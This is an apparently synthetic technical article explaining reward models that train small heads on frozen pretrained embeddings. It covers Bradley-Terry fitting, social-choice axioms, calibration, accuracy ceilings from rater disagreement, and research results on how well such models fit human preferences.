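# Reward models built on frozen pretrained embeddings: fit to human choices, new raters and optimised policies

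## How a reward model on a frozen embedding works

A reward model is a function that gives a numerical score to an AI system's output, such as a chatbot's answer or a generated picture, to estimate how much people would like it. Developers fit it to records of human judgement and then use it in place of people, who are too slow and expensive to rate every output that a large model produces during training. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used method for turning a raw language model into an assistant.

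One way to build a reward model with little compute is to start from an encoder, a network already trained on a large body of text or images. The developer freezes the encoder, meaning its weights stay unchanged, and runs each output through it to get a list of numbers called an embedding. The developer then trains only a small function, the head, to turn the embedding into a score. For example, the LAION aesthetic predictor, an open tool, rates how attractive an image is from the embedding of a frozen image encoder. Developers need to check how well such a model's scores fit human choices, and whether the fit survives when different people judge or when another model learns to produce high-scoring outputs.

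### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons between answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with many language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that its information may be out of date, and the user prefers this second answer. Developers collect choices like this because most people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

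The encoder converts the prompt x and an output y together into the embedding φ(x, y). When the encoder is a language model, the embedding is typically its internal state at the last token or an average over tokens. The architecture determines how many numbers the embedding contains, such as 768 for the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The developer chooses which layer to take these numbers from, and the choice affects accuracy. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained heads on frozen models that process both images and text, and the last layer was never the best one. On one of those models, using an intermediate layer instead of the last raised benchmark accuracy by 5.8 percentage points.

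The simplest head is linear:

r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y)

Here w holds one weight for each number in the embedding, and the score r is the weighted sum. Training consists of choosing w.

To connect scores with choices, most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

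The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a large lead gives a probability close to one. Training then looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. For a comparison in which the rater preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the loss to minimise is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

This loss equals log 2, about 0.69, when both outputs get the same score, and approaches zero as the preferred output's score rises further above the other's (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026, *OR Else*). A useful baseline is therefore an average loss of log 2, which is what a head gets if it gives every output the same score.

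With a linear head, the difference between the two scores is w · φ(x, y⁺) − w · φ(x, y⁻) = w · d, where d = φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻) is the difference between the embeddings. The loss becomes −log σ(w · d), which is the loss for logistic regression on embedding differences, without an intercept.

Logistic regression has a convex loss, and Li and colleagues show that with a fixed quadratic penalty on the weights there is a single best w, which gradient descent reaches from any starting point. Training a whole network comes with no such guarantee. Anything the two embeddings share cancels in d, so comparisons provide no information about the weight of a coordinate that depends only on the prompt. For the same reason, the scores have no fixed zero, and the zero may shift from prompt to prompt. A score of 0.8 for an answer about cooking and 0.3 for an answer about tax law therefore does not mean the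 cooking answer is better.

The original Bradley-Terry model gave each item a separate strength, which works for chess players who meet repeatedly. A reward model on a frozen embedding instead computes each output's strength from its features. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) calls this Bradley-Terry regression. The reward model can therefore score an output that nobody has compared with another, but that score depends entirely on weights learned from earlier outputs.

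### One comparison by hand

Suppose that the embedding has only two numbers, which track factual accuracy and length. (Real coordinates rarely have such clear meanings.) The preferred answer has the embedding (3, 1) and the other answer has (2, 2), so the difference is (1, −1). If the current weights are (2, 0), the scores are 6 and 4, the score difference is 2 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 2, and σ(2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2)) ≈ 0.88. The model gives the rater's actual choice a probability of about 88%, so the loss is about 0.13. If the rater had chosen the other answer, the loss would have been about 2.13.

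A step of gradient descent adds to w the embedding difference multiplied by the step size and by the probability the model gave to the wrong choice. With a step size of 1, the change is 0.12 × (1, −1), the new weights are about (2.12, −0.12), and the predicted probability rises to 0.90. The second weight is no longer zero. The head now slightly penalises length, because the more accurate answer in this comparison was also the shorter one. Only further comparisons in which accuracy and length vary separately can show which of the two the rater cared about.

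The head can be nonlinear. Rane and colleagues used a small network with one hidden layer and about a million weights on top of a 2,048-number embedding. The loss stays the same, but fitting the head is no longer plain logistic regression. Other developers fit the head to numerical ratings instead of comparisons.

### What stays frozen, and when

In a fully fine-tuned reward model, the same loss updates the encoder's weights as well as the head's. *ResponseRank* (2025), for example, trains its reward models by updating all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a scalar head. Because this changes the embedding, training can create a distinction that the pretrained network did not represent well. With a frozen encoder, the head can use only the information already in the embedding.

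Many systems fall between a fully frozen encoder and full fine-tuning. The reward model in *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) keeps its vision encoder frozen while the language network and the head train. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) first adapted a Qwen3 language model on 95,017 preference pairs with LoRA, a technique that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then froze the adapted model and fitted five linear heads to quality scores that two other language models had given to the answers in 9,400 pairs. Because preference data had already shaped the frozen encoder, the heads' accuracy is weak evidence about what an untouched pretrained embedding contains.

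"Frozen" also has a second meaning, which causes confusion. Developers normally hold a finished reward model fixed while they train another model against it, and Sun and van der Schaar, like many others, call the reward model "frozen" at that stage, even if it was fully fine-tuned. The pipeline of Rane and colleagues involves both meanings. They trained a head on a frozen 1-billion-parameter Llama encoder with 8,000 comparisons, then fixed the whole reward model and reused it in every later run. It ranked only 60–61% of its own training pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50%, so Rane and colleagues don't treat the scores of their optimised models as a measure of human preference.

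### Why freeze the encoder

An obvious reason to freeze the embedding is that training takes much less computation. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) timed the training of several reward models on 10,000 samples. A three-layer head on stored embeddings took 28 seconds on a CPU, while adapting the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with LoRA took 4,755 seconds (79 minutes) on a GPU. Their head had fewer than 600,000 weights. Li and colleagues' smallest linear head had 2,048 weights, and they estimate that their method needs about a thousandth of the computation of full fine-tuning.

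Because the encoder never changes, its embeddings can also be stored and reused in later experiments. Sun and colleagues saved embeddings for 500 responses to each of 2,000 test prompts, and a new head can score them all in about a minute. They estimate that a comparable evaluation with language-model reward models, across three response-generating models and two datasets, would need six million forward passes and over 100 hours of GPU time. With stored embeddings, they trained and evaluated 12,000 reward models in under a day without a GPU. This makes it practical to repeat an experiment often enough to tell a real effect from chance.

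The more interesting reason to freeze the embedding is scarce data. Sun and colleagues varied the number of comparisons from 500 to 10,000 and the share of wrong labels from about 5% to about 45%. When labels were few or very noisy, heads on frozen embeddings matched or outperformed the fine-tuned language models, as one would expect, since a small head has less capacity to fit noise. With plentiful, clean labels on a dataset about helpfulness, the fine-tuned Gemma model performed best. The labels came from another reward model, so the experiment measures how well each method recovers that model's preferences rather than people's. Sun and colleagues also concede that training whole networks end to end has prevailed across most of deep learning, and that the case for freezing may not last as computing gets cheaper.

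### Using the score to optimise a policy

The model that produces the outputs is called the policy. The simplest way to improve its outputs with a reward model is best-of-n, which samples n outputs for the same prompt, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning updates them step by step so that high-scoring outputs become more probable.

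A learned score is most reliable for outputs like those in its training data, so developers usually add a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the reference policy, which is the policy before optimisation. They usually measure drift by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same outputs. The KL budget is the amount of divergence the developer permits, and it is a rough measure of how much the policy has been optimised. Best-of-n also diverges from the reference policy, by an amount that rises slowly with n. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, so they warn against using it to compare methods.

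The proxy reward is the learned score that the policy is optimised to increase, and the gold reward is whatever an experiment treats as the truth. Fresh human judgements would be the natural gold reward, but they are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large model, optimised policies against the smaller models, and then scored those policies with the large one. This method can reveal over-optimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. All of these reward models were fine-tuned language models. The same method can be used with frozen embeddings, but the numerical results may not be the same.

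### Three tests that are easy to confuse

For most published accuracy figures, researchers set some comparisons aside and count how often the reward model gives the preferred output the higher score, with half a point for a tie, as defined in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). The outputs are new to the head, but the raters usually are not, because a random split of the comparisons leaves the same raters in both the training and test sets.

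**New raters** are people who contributed no training data. A reward model that predicts familiar raters' held-out choices may still fail to predict new raters' choices, because the held-out choices reflect the same tastes the weights were fitted to. In the worked example, a rater whose true weights were (0, 2) would choose the first answer 12% of the time instead of 88%. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that raters' culture and lived experience can change their judgements drastically. The standard Bradley-Terry model has no term for the rater and, as Liu and colleagues observe, assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism. PRISM, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, is one of the few datasets large and varied enough to test that assumption.

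A reward model that predicts new raters' choices well on ordinary outputs may still fail on the outputs of an optimised policy. Optimisation selects the outputs with the highest scores, and an output can score highly because it is good or because the head overrates it. Errors that hardly affect an average over typical outputs can then dominate the result. Li and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem with their frozen-encoder heads, whose ranking on reward benchmarks did not predict their ranking in best-of-n selection.

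Passing the hardest test also does not guarantee passing the others. A reward model fitted to one person's choices could hold up well under optimisation, as judged by that person, and still serve everyone else badly. A result about optimised outputs therefore means little unless we know whose judgement is the gold standard.

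## What a score computed from a fixed embedding can express

Any reward of the form g(φ(x, y)) has two limits, no matter how many comparisons the developer collects or how flexible the head g is. First, two outputs with the same embedding must get the same score, because the embedding is the head's only input. Second, each score is a single number, so the scores put all the outputs for a prompt in one order. If A scores above B and B scores above C, then A must score above C.

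Pooled human choices may not follow a single order, even when each rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. Any reward model will get at least one of the three majorities wrong.

### Embedding loss and agreement cost

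*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's error between these two limits. Let p(y, y′) be the probability that a rater prefers y to y′, averaged over all raters. A predictor that outputs p exactly for every pair has the lowest possible loss, and a reward model's excess loss is its own loss minus that minimum.

Now let p_φ(y, y′) be the average of p over all pairs whose embeddings match those of y and y′. This is the best prediction that anyone could make from the embeddings alone. For any reward r built on φ,

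excess loss = E[KL(p ‖ p_φ)] + E[KL(p_φ ‖ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))]

E denotes the average over prompts and random pairs of outputs. KL(a ‖ b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)) is the extra loss from predicting probability b when the true probability is a.

The first term, the embedding loss, depends only on φ and is zero if every output has its own embedding. The second term, the agreement cost, is the gap between the best predictions the embedding allows and the reward's predictions. The equation is exact because the total excess loss is the average of KL(p ‖ σ), and the ratio p/σ inside the logarithm splits into p/p_φ times p_φ/σ. Both p_φ and σ are constant across pairs with the same embeddings, so averaging over those pairs replaces p with p_φ as the weight on log(p_φ/σ).

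The name "agreement cost" is a little misleading, because the term includes everything the head fails to fit, whatever the reason. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give an example with three outputs whose embeddings are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2. A linear head can rank them only in ascending or descending order, which are two of the six possible rankings. If every rater liked the middle output best, the embedding loss would be zero and there would be no cycle, but a linear head would still have a positive agreement cost. The term measures disagreement among raters only when the head is flexible enough to use everything in the embedding.

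### Three outputs in a circle

Dong and colleagues illustrate the two terms with one prompt and three outputs. Pooled raters prefer y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃, and y₃ to y₁, each with probability 2/3. The outputs have the two-bit features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

Suppose first that the embedding keeps only the first bit. Then y₁ and y₃ have the same embedding and must get the same score, so the model predicts that raters prefer y₁ to y₃ with probability 1/2, when the true probability is 1/3. Raters prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability 2/3 and y₃ to y₂ with probability 1/3, but the embedding can't distinguish these two comparisons, so the prediction for both is their average, 1/2. So p_φ is 1/2 for every pair, and a reward that scores all three outputs equally matches it perfectly. The agreement cost is zero, and the embedding loss is KL(2/3 ‖ 1/2), about 0.057 for each comparison of two different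 outputs.

With both bits, the embedding separates all three outputs and the embedding loss disappears. To predict a probability of 2/3, the reward needs a score difference of log 2, since σ(log 2) = 2/3. It would therefore have to satisfy

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = log 2, r(y₂) − r(y₃) = log 2, r(y₃) − r(y₁) = log 2

The left-hand sides add up to zero whatever the scores are, while the right-hand sides add up to 3 log 2, about 2.08, so no scalar reward can fit all three. By symmetry, the best fit again scores all three outputs equally, which adds 0.057 to the loss per comparison.

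The second bit therefore moves the loss from one term to the other without changing the total. The result differs if the pooled preferences follow an order. Suppose that raters prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability 2/3, y₂ to y₃ with probability 2/3, and y₁ to y₃ with probability 4/5. The scores 2 log 2, log 2 and 0 fit these probabilities exactly, but the model can assign those scores only if the embedding separates y₁ from y₃.

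| Pooled preferences | Embedding | Embedding loss | Lowest agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | One bit | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Cycle | Two bits | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Consistent order | One bit | 0.102 | 0 | 0.102 |
| Consistent order | Two bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Does a richer embedding make the fit worse?

Dong and colleagues argue that the two terms generally move in opposite directions as the embedding grows, so the smallest and largest embeddings can both be poor choices. Their argument assumes that the embeddings are nested, meaning that any two outputs with the same richer embedding also have the same coarser one. This holds when a developer adds coordinates to an embedding or appends further layers of the same encoder. It may not hold when the developer switches to a bigger encoder, which could lose distinctions that the smaller one made.

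Under this assumption, each refinement averages p over smaller groups of pairs, so the mean squared gap between p and p_φ can only shrink or stay the same. Refinement can also bring back cycles that the coarser embedding had averaged away. With a constant embedding, p_φ is 1/2 everywhere and has no cycles. As p_φ gets closer to p, any cycle with clear majorities must eventually appear in p_φ, and each cycle that appears adds to the loss of agreement.

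The theorem is weaker than this summary may suggest. It proves only that a lower bound on how often cycles appear rises, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the frequency itself might not rise at every step. The bound also covers only rewards whose predicted probabilities are no more extreme than p_φ. It can be loose as well. For the three-output cycle it is about 0.012, while the true value is 0.038 (both averages include draws of an output against itself, which contribute zero).

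They tested the theory on human preferences from Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (judgements of chatbot dialogues). They embedded the items with frozen sentence encoders, MiniLM and MPNet, reduced the embeddings to different dimensions, and fitted one score to each group of items that shared a reduced embedding. As the dimension grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate dimension on Jester and Sushi, and they say only that this may also be true for MT-Bench.

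If a richer embedding contains everything in a coarser one, a flexible head can ignore the extra coordinates and reproduce any reward that the coarser embedding allowed. Enriching the embedding therefore can't raise the lowest achievable total. A minimum at an intermediate dimension must come from how the researchers fitted or restricted the scores, so it does not show that developers should coarsen their embeddings. Dong and colleagues fitted the scores by gradient descent with a shrinking step size, and because a finer embedding has more groups to fit, the optimiser may have stopped before reaching the best scores. They found similar curves for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. There they held one policy fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group, so nothing made the scores optimal at any dimension.

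With limited data, a richer embedding can do worse because the head fits noise, but that would be equally true for a single rater whose choices contain no cycles.

In Dong and colleagues' model, every rater follows Bradley-Terry with their own rewards, so the agreement cost is zero for a single rater if the embedding separates the outputs and the head is flexible. Pooling raters creates it, and this can happen even without a cycle. Suppose one rater gives A, B and C the rewards 4, 2 and 0, while another is indifferent and picks at random. Together they prefer A to B 69% of the time and B to C 69% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model that matched both figures would predict that they prefer A to C 83% of the time, but they do so only 74% of the time. A scalar reward can therefore rank the three outputs correctly but cannot match all three probabilities. Giving each rater separate weights removes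 the problem if there is enough data on each rater.

Unfreezing the encoder does not reliably solve the problem either. Dong and colleagues analysed a loop that refits the embedding and reward, then shifts the outputs towards those with high scores. The loop can settle only where the reward is constant on the data, and the total excess loss rose in a ten-round synthetic test.

### When each rater is a direction in the embedding

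*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the narrower case in which every rater's preferences are linear in the same embedding, under the name linear social choice. Each rater i has a weight vector vᵢ and prefers whichever output has the higher vᵢ · φ. The developer fits a linear head with a single weight vector w to all the raters' comparisons.

Ge and colleagues check the fitted reward against two axioms from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires the reward to score one output above another whenever every rater prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some linear reward agrees with the majority on every pair, the fitted reward produces that same ranking. They prove that fitting a linear reward with Bradley-Terry, or with any of a broad class of convex losses, can violate both axioms, even when every rater supplies a complete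 ranking.

The following example shows how the violation of Pareto optimality happens. Suppose that two-thirds of raters have the weights (1, 1) and one-third have the weights (−1, 0). Three outputs have the embeddings a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). The larger group ranks them a, b, c, and the smaller group ranks them c, b, a. The best Bradley-Terry fit spaces the three scores evenly, which gives w ≈ (0.47, 0).

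Now add a near-copy of c at c′ = (−0.01, 0.02), along with similar near-copies of a and b. Both groups score c′ at 0.01 and c at 0, so everyone prefers c′. The near-copies barely change the fit, and the fitted reward gives c′ a score of about −0.005. It has reversed a unanimous preference. (Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the original proof contains an incorrect weight vector, but the theorem survives the correction.)

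Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why. When raters disagree about a comparison, a larger score difference reduces the loss for one group and increases it for the other, so disagreement keeps the weights small. Comparisons that are common, or whose embeddings lie far apart, have the most influence on those weights. Since c and c′ have nearly identical embeddings, ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss.

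In this example the harm is small, because the two outputs are nearly identical. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, and we cannot infer from the theorem how often violations occur. Nasipuri and colleagues add a small correction to each output's linear score and compute the least total correction that would satisfy the axioms. Because the corrections exist only for outputs in the dataset, the researchers also fit a linear reward designed to need few of them. On real preference data with labels from individual annotators, this reward had 16% fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than ordinary linear Bradley-Terry. Violations therefore occur in practice, and some can be avoided without changing the embedding.

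Bradley-Terry violates the two axioms for different reasons. It violates Pareto optimality because the restricted head limits which scores the reward model can assign to outputs. Without that restriction, it would satisfy Pareto optimality but still violate majority consistency, because of how its loss weighs votes.

Training only on the majority's choice for each pair restores majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule that uses only majorities can guarantee Pareto optimality. Their alternative, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, satisfies both properties. It fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it considers the outputs that some linear reward could place there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one that wins the most majority contests. The rule runs in polynomial time, but using it means giving up ordinary loss minimisation.

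### Changing the head or changing the data

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a more flexible head, trained with the usual loss, does not guarantee Pareto optimality: the reward model can still reverse unanimous preferences. This can happen with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and with networks that have one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on the size of the weights. Two-dimensional embeddings and three raters are enough, but the counterexamples grow with the head, and a polynomial of degree k needs k(k + 1) + 2 outputs in their construction. For any given head of these kinds, some dataset therefore produces a failure, but a developer with a particular dataset may still benefit from a more flexible head.

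Changing the data works better, at least in an ideal case. Suppose the embedding differences between compared outputs have the same length and point in all directions equally often. Then a linear reward fitted with Bradley-Terry satisfies Pareto optimality, provided at least two raters have different directions. This guarantee also covers pairs that nobody compared.

The proof relies on the symmetry of such data, which makes each rater's contribution to the loss depend only on the length of w and its angle to that rater's weights. If w reversed a unanimous preference, some rotation would bring it closer to every rater's weights at once and lower the loss for all of them, so w could not be the best fit.

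Hollender and Kraiczy give a case where the directions of the embedding differences are uniform but their lengths vary, and Pareto optimality fails again, so both conditions matter. A developer can easily equalise the lengths by dividing each embedding difference by its length before computing the loss. Making the directions uniform is much harder because real answers do not differ in random directions, so developers would have to reweight the comparisons they have or collect new ones. A few thousand comparisons on an embedding of 4,096 numbers will not come close to uniform coverage. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many samples it would take.

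Dong and colleagues credit this work with showing that reweighting can enforce both axioms, but the theorem covers only Pareto optimality. Majority consistency fails even with perfectly uniform data, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable here. If 51% of votes come from one direction and 49% from another, majority consistency requires the reward to follow the 51% entirely, so a tiny shift in votes would switch it to the other direction. A compromise between the two may be preferable.

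### What comparisons reveal when Bradley-Terry is false

If no scalar reward matches the pooled choices, it is unclear what the fitted scores mean. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts with the probability that one output beats another, for each prompt and each pair that raters compared, which can be estimated from the data without any model. Bradley-Terry holds exactly when each output has a positive strength h(y) such that the odds of y beating y′ are h(y)/h(y′) for every compared pair. It fails for the three-output cycle because the odds of 2 at each step multiply to 8 around the cycle, while ratios of strengths would multiply to 1.

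When the condition fails, training with unlimited data converges to the closest available Bradley-Terry model, meaning the one with the smallest KL divergence from the true probabilities, averaged over pairs according to how often each pair appears in the data. Pukdee and colleagues checked this on synthetic choices altered so that Bradley-Terry was false but the closest Bradley-Terry model stayed the same. As the data grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the typical error in the learned scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The predicted probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points when Bradley-Terry was true, because even the closest Bradley-Terry model differed from the true probabilities.

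The Bradley-Terry model holds exactly with a scalar score if, given the prompt, the preferred output is drawn from one source and the rejected output is drawn independently from another. The score is then the log of the ratio between the output's probability under the first source and its probability under the second. There is more reason to doubt the model when people create the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, because the two are then not independent.

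The same raters with the same preferences can produce different rewards, because the closest fit depends on which pairs appear. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews a result showing that, if the reward can give every output any score and comparisons are unlimited, fitting a Bradley-Terry model ranks outputs by their Borda score. An output's Borda score is the probability that it beats an output drawn at random from those sampled for comparison, so the ranking can change with the sample. The result holds whether or not the raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

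In the three-output cycle, equal sampling gives every output a Borda score of 1/2. If instead half of the sampled outputs are y₃ and a quarter each are y₁ and y₂, the scores become 0.46 for y₁, 0.54 for y₂ and 0.50 for y₃, counting a comparison of an output with itself as half a win. The reward model now ranks y₂ first because y₂ does well against y₃, the most common output. This could easily happen in practice, because a language model often produces many paraphrases of one answer.

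Borda scores favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others dislike, so even a reward model that fits its data as well as possible can make a chatbot blander. If developers first replace each pair's votes with the majority's choice, answers are ranked by how many others they beat in a majority vote. Either way, the developer has chosen a voting rule, perhaps without realising it. A linear head on a frozen embedding may not follow either rule exactly, because there are many rankings it cannot produce.

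Even if the Bradley-Terry model is true, the choice of pairs limits what a linear head can learn. The problem arises along any direction in which the compared outputs hardly differ, and coordinates that depend only on the prompt are the extreme case. Pukdee and colleagues quantify this with connectivity, which for a linear head measures how much the comparisons vary along the least-covered direction. They trained linear heads on frozen embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets, and tested them all on the UltraFeedback dataset.

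Two datasets that emphasise safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had low connectivity to the test data, and their heads reached 74.0% and 74.8% accuracy. SHP had the highest connectivity and its head reached 78.4%, even though it separated outputs by smaller score differences. UltraFeedback's own training pairs gave the highest accuracy, 82.2%. Accuracy did not always rise with connectivity, since PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but slightly higher accuracy. These figures show how much the choice of training comparisons matters for a fixed embedding. They are weaker evidence of how well the heads would predict people's choices, because the test labels came from another reward model.

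## How well frozen-embedding models fit human choices

A small head on a frozen language model usually predicts real human choices better than chance, but sometimes only modestly. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, fitted heads to Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a language model with no reward-model training. The comparisons came from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose between two final replies in a conversation with an assistant. After training on 32,000 pairs, a linear head picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of 8,000 held-out pairs, and a small neural network that scored each reply separately picked it in 64.9%. Always choosing the longer reply would have been right in 51.8%, so the heads were not simply measuring length.

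The dataset can matter more than the encoder. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), linear heads on frozen language models from several families, including Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2, reached about 58–62% on HH-RLHF and 75–80% on Nectar. But Nectar's rankings come from GPT-4, so the higher figures measure how well the heads predict GPT-4's judgements rather than human choices.

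Much higher accuracies on HH-RLHF deserve suspicion. An earlier version of Kirin's paper reported 95.2% for a network that read both replies together. The preferred reply always came first in the test, and the network had learned to favour whichever reply came first. When Kirin reran the test and swapped the replies, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.2%. Averaged over both orders, it was 64.7%. A linear head on embedding differences with no intercept can't have this bias, because swapping the replies only flips the sign of its score. Careless data preparation can still affect it, though. In the second version of the paper, Kirin had cut long conversations from the end, which removed the final replies and left 7.7% of the held-out pairs identical.

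### Accuracy, likelihood and calibration

Accuracy depends only on which output gets the higher score. Multiplying every weight in a linear head by ten leaves its accuracy unchanged but makes its predicted probabilities far more extreme. Likelihood measures how much probability the model gave to the choices people made. Calibration measures how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. When a calibrated model predicts a 70% chance that raters will choose an output, they choose it about 70% of the time.

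Suppose a head is right about 61.5% of pairs and always gives its favoured reply a probability of 0.615. It is calibrated, and its average log loss is 0.666, slightly better than the 0.693 (log 2) from predicting 50% every time. If it instead always gave its favoured reply a probability of 0.9, its accuracy would be the same, but its loss would be 0.951, worse than that baseline. Calibration isn't enough either, since a head that always predicts 50% can be perfectly calibrated without indicating which reply people are more likely to choose.

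Published tests of frozen-embedding reward models mostly report accuracy or the quality of the outputs the models select, so we know little about the likelihood they assign to human choices or how well calibrated they are. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that this matters less than it seems, because a reward model only needs to rank outputs correctly. Any transformation of its scores that preserves the order leaves the best output on top.

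This is correct for best-of-n, but reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the score differences. The optimal policy gives each output a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty, and stretching some reward differences more than others changes how much probability each output gains.

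### The ceiling set by disagreement

No model can predict every choice if raters disagree, but the best achievable accuracy is different from the rate at which raters agree, and a model can exceed that rate. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation* puts agreement between HH-RLHF annotators at about 63% and infers that heads with 60–62% accuracy are close to the limit. Kirin reaches 64.9%.

The rate at which raters agree with each other doesn't determine the best accuracy a model can reach. Let q be the share of raters who prefer the more popular output in a pair. Two random raters agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². A model that always predicts the more popular output matches a random rater with probability q, which is higher unless raters are unanimous or evenly split. If q is 0.755 for every pair, raters agree 63% of the time and the best possible accuracy is 75.5%. If raters are instead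 unanimous on 26% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, agreement and the best possible accuracy are both 63%.

All other patterns of disagreement fall between these two cases, so agreement of 63% implies a ceiling on accuracy somewhere between 63% and about 76%. Finding the exact ceiling would require several raters to judge the same pairs. Without it, a linear head at 61.5% could be 1.5 points below the ceiling or about 14. The ceiling applies only to models that don't know who is choosing, so a model with information about the rater could exceed it.

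*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compares a reward model built on a frozen network with one whose whole network was fine-tuned. Both started from Gemma-2B-it, a small instruction-tuned language model, and were trained on 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. On the same held-out comparisons, the frozen model with a nonlinear head reached 63.8% accuracy, and the fine-tuned model reached 72.1%. Noise in the labels can't explain that gap, because both models had the same labels.

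### What the convergence theorem guarantees

It isn't obvious that a Bradley-Terry model should work on reward data, because each output appears in so few comparisons. Estimating N separate strengths takes on the order of N log N comparisons, but a typical reward dataset has only about N/2 for N outputs, since most outputs appear once. Sun, Shen and Ton contrast this with a public chatbot leaderboard that had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, so each chatbot appeared in over 26,000 on average. With reward data, the model has to use embeddings to apply what it learns from some outputs' comparisons to other outputs.

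Sun, Shen and Ton prove that it can. They assume that the true reward is a smooth function of a known embedding and that training gets close to the lowest achievable Bradley-Terry loss. With a neural-network head of suitable size, the predicted probabilities then converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons n grows. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, the bound on the error (a truncated KL divergence) shrinks in proportion to

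n^(−(1 + α)s / ((1 + α)s + d))

Here d is the number of coordinates in the embedding, s measures how smooth the reward is, and α, between 0 and 1, is larger when the data contain fewer lopsided comparisons.

Suppose s = 2 and α = 1. With a four-number embedding, the exponent is −1/2, so four times as much data halves the bound. With the 2,048 numbers in a Gemma 2B embedding, halving the bound would take 2⁵¹³ times as much data. The theorem shows the method is sound in principle, but it doesn't explain why tens of thousands of comparisons are useful in practice. Presumably they are useful because the reward depends on far fewer directions than the embedding contains. The theorem also assumes that the embedding keeps everything the reward depends on, which is often in doubt.

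The proof converts an error in a predicted probability p into an error in a reward difference by dividing by roughly p(1 − p), which multiplies the error by 4 when p is 0.5 and by about 100 when p is 0.99. Sun, Shen and Ton therefore recommend comparing outputs with fairly similar rewards. In their experiments, however, training on pairs of nearly equal quality often produced heads that were of little use for selecting answers.

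### An ordinary classifier as the reward model

A developer who needs only the order of the outputs does not need the Bradley-Terry loss. Sun, Shen and Ton propose splitting each comparison into two examples, one labelled "won" and the other "lost", and training an ordinary classifier on them. The classifier can be an off-the-shelf method such as LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, and its log-odds of winning serve as the reward. In effect, the classifier estimates how often an output beats its typical opponents. This is close to the Borda score, which a flexible Bradley-Terry model also ranks by.

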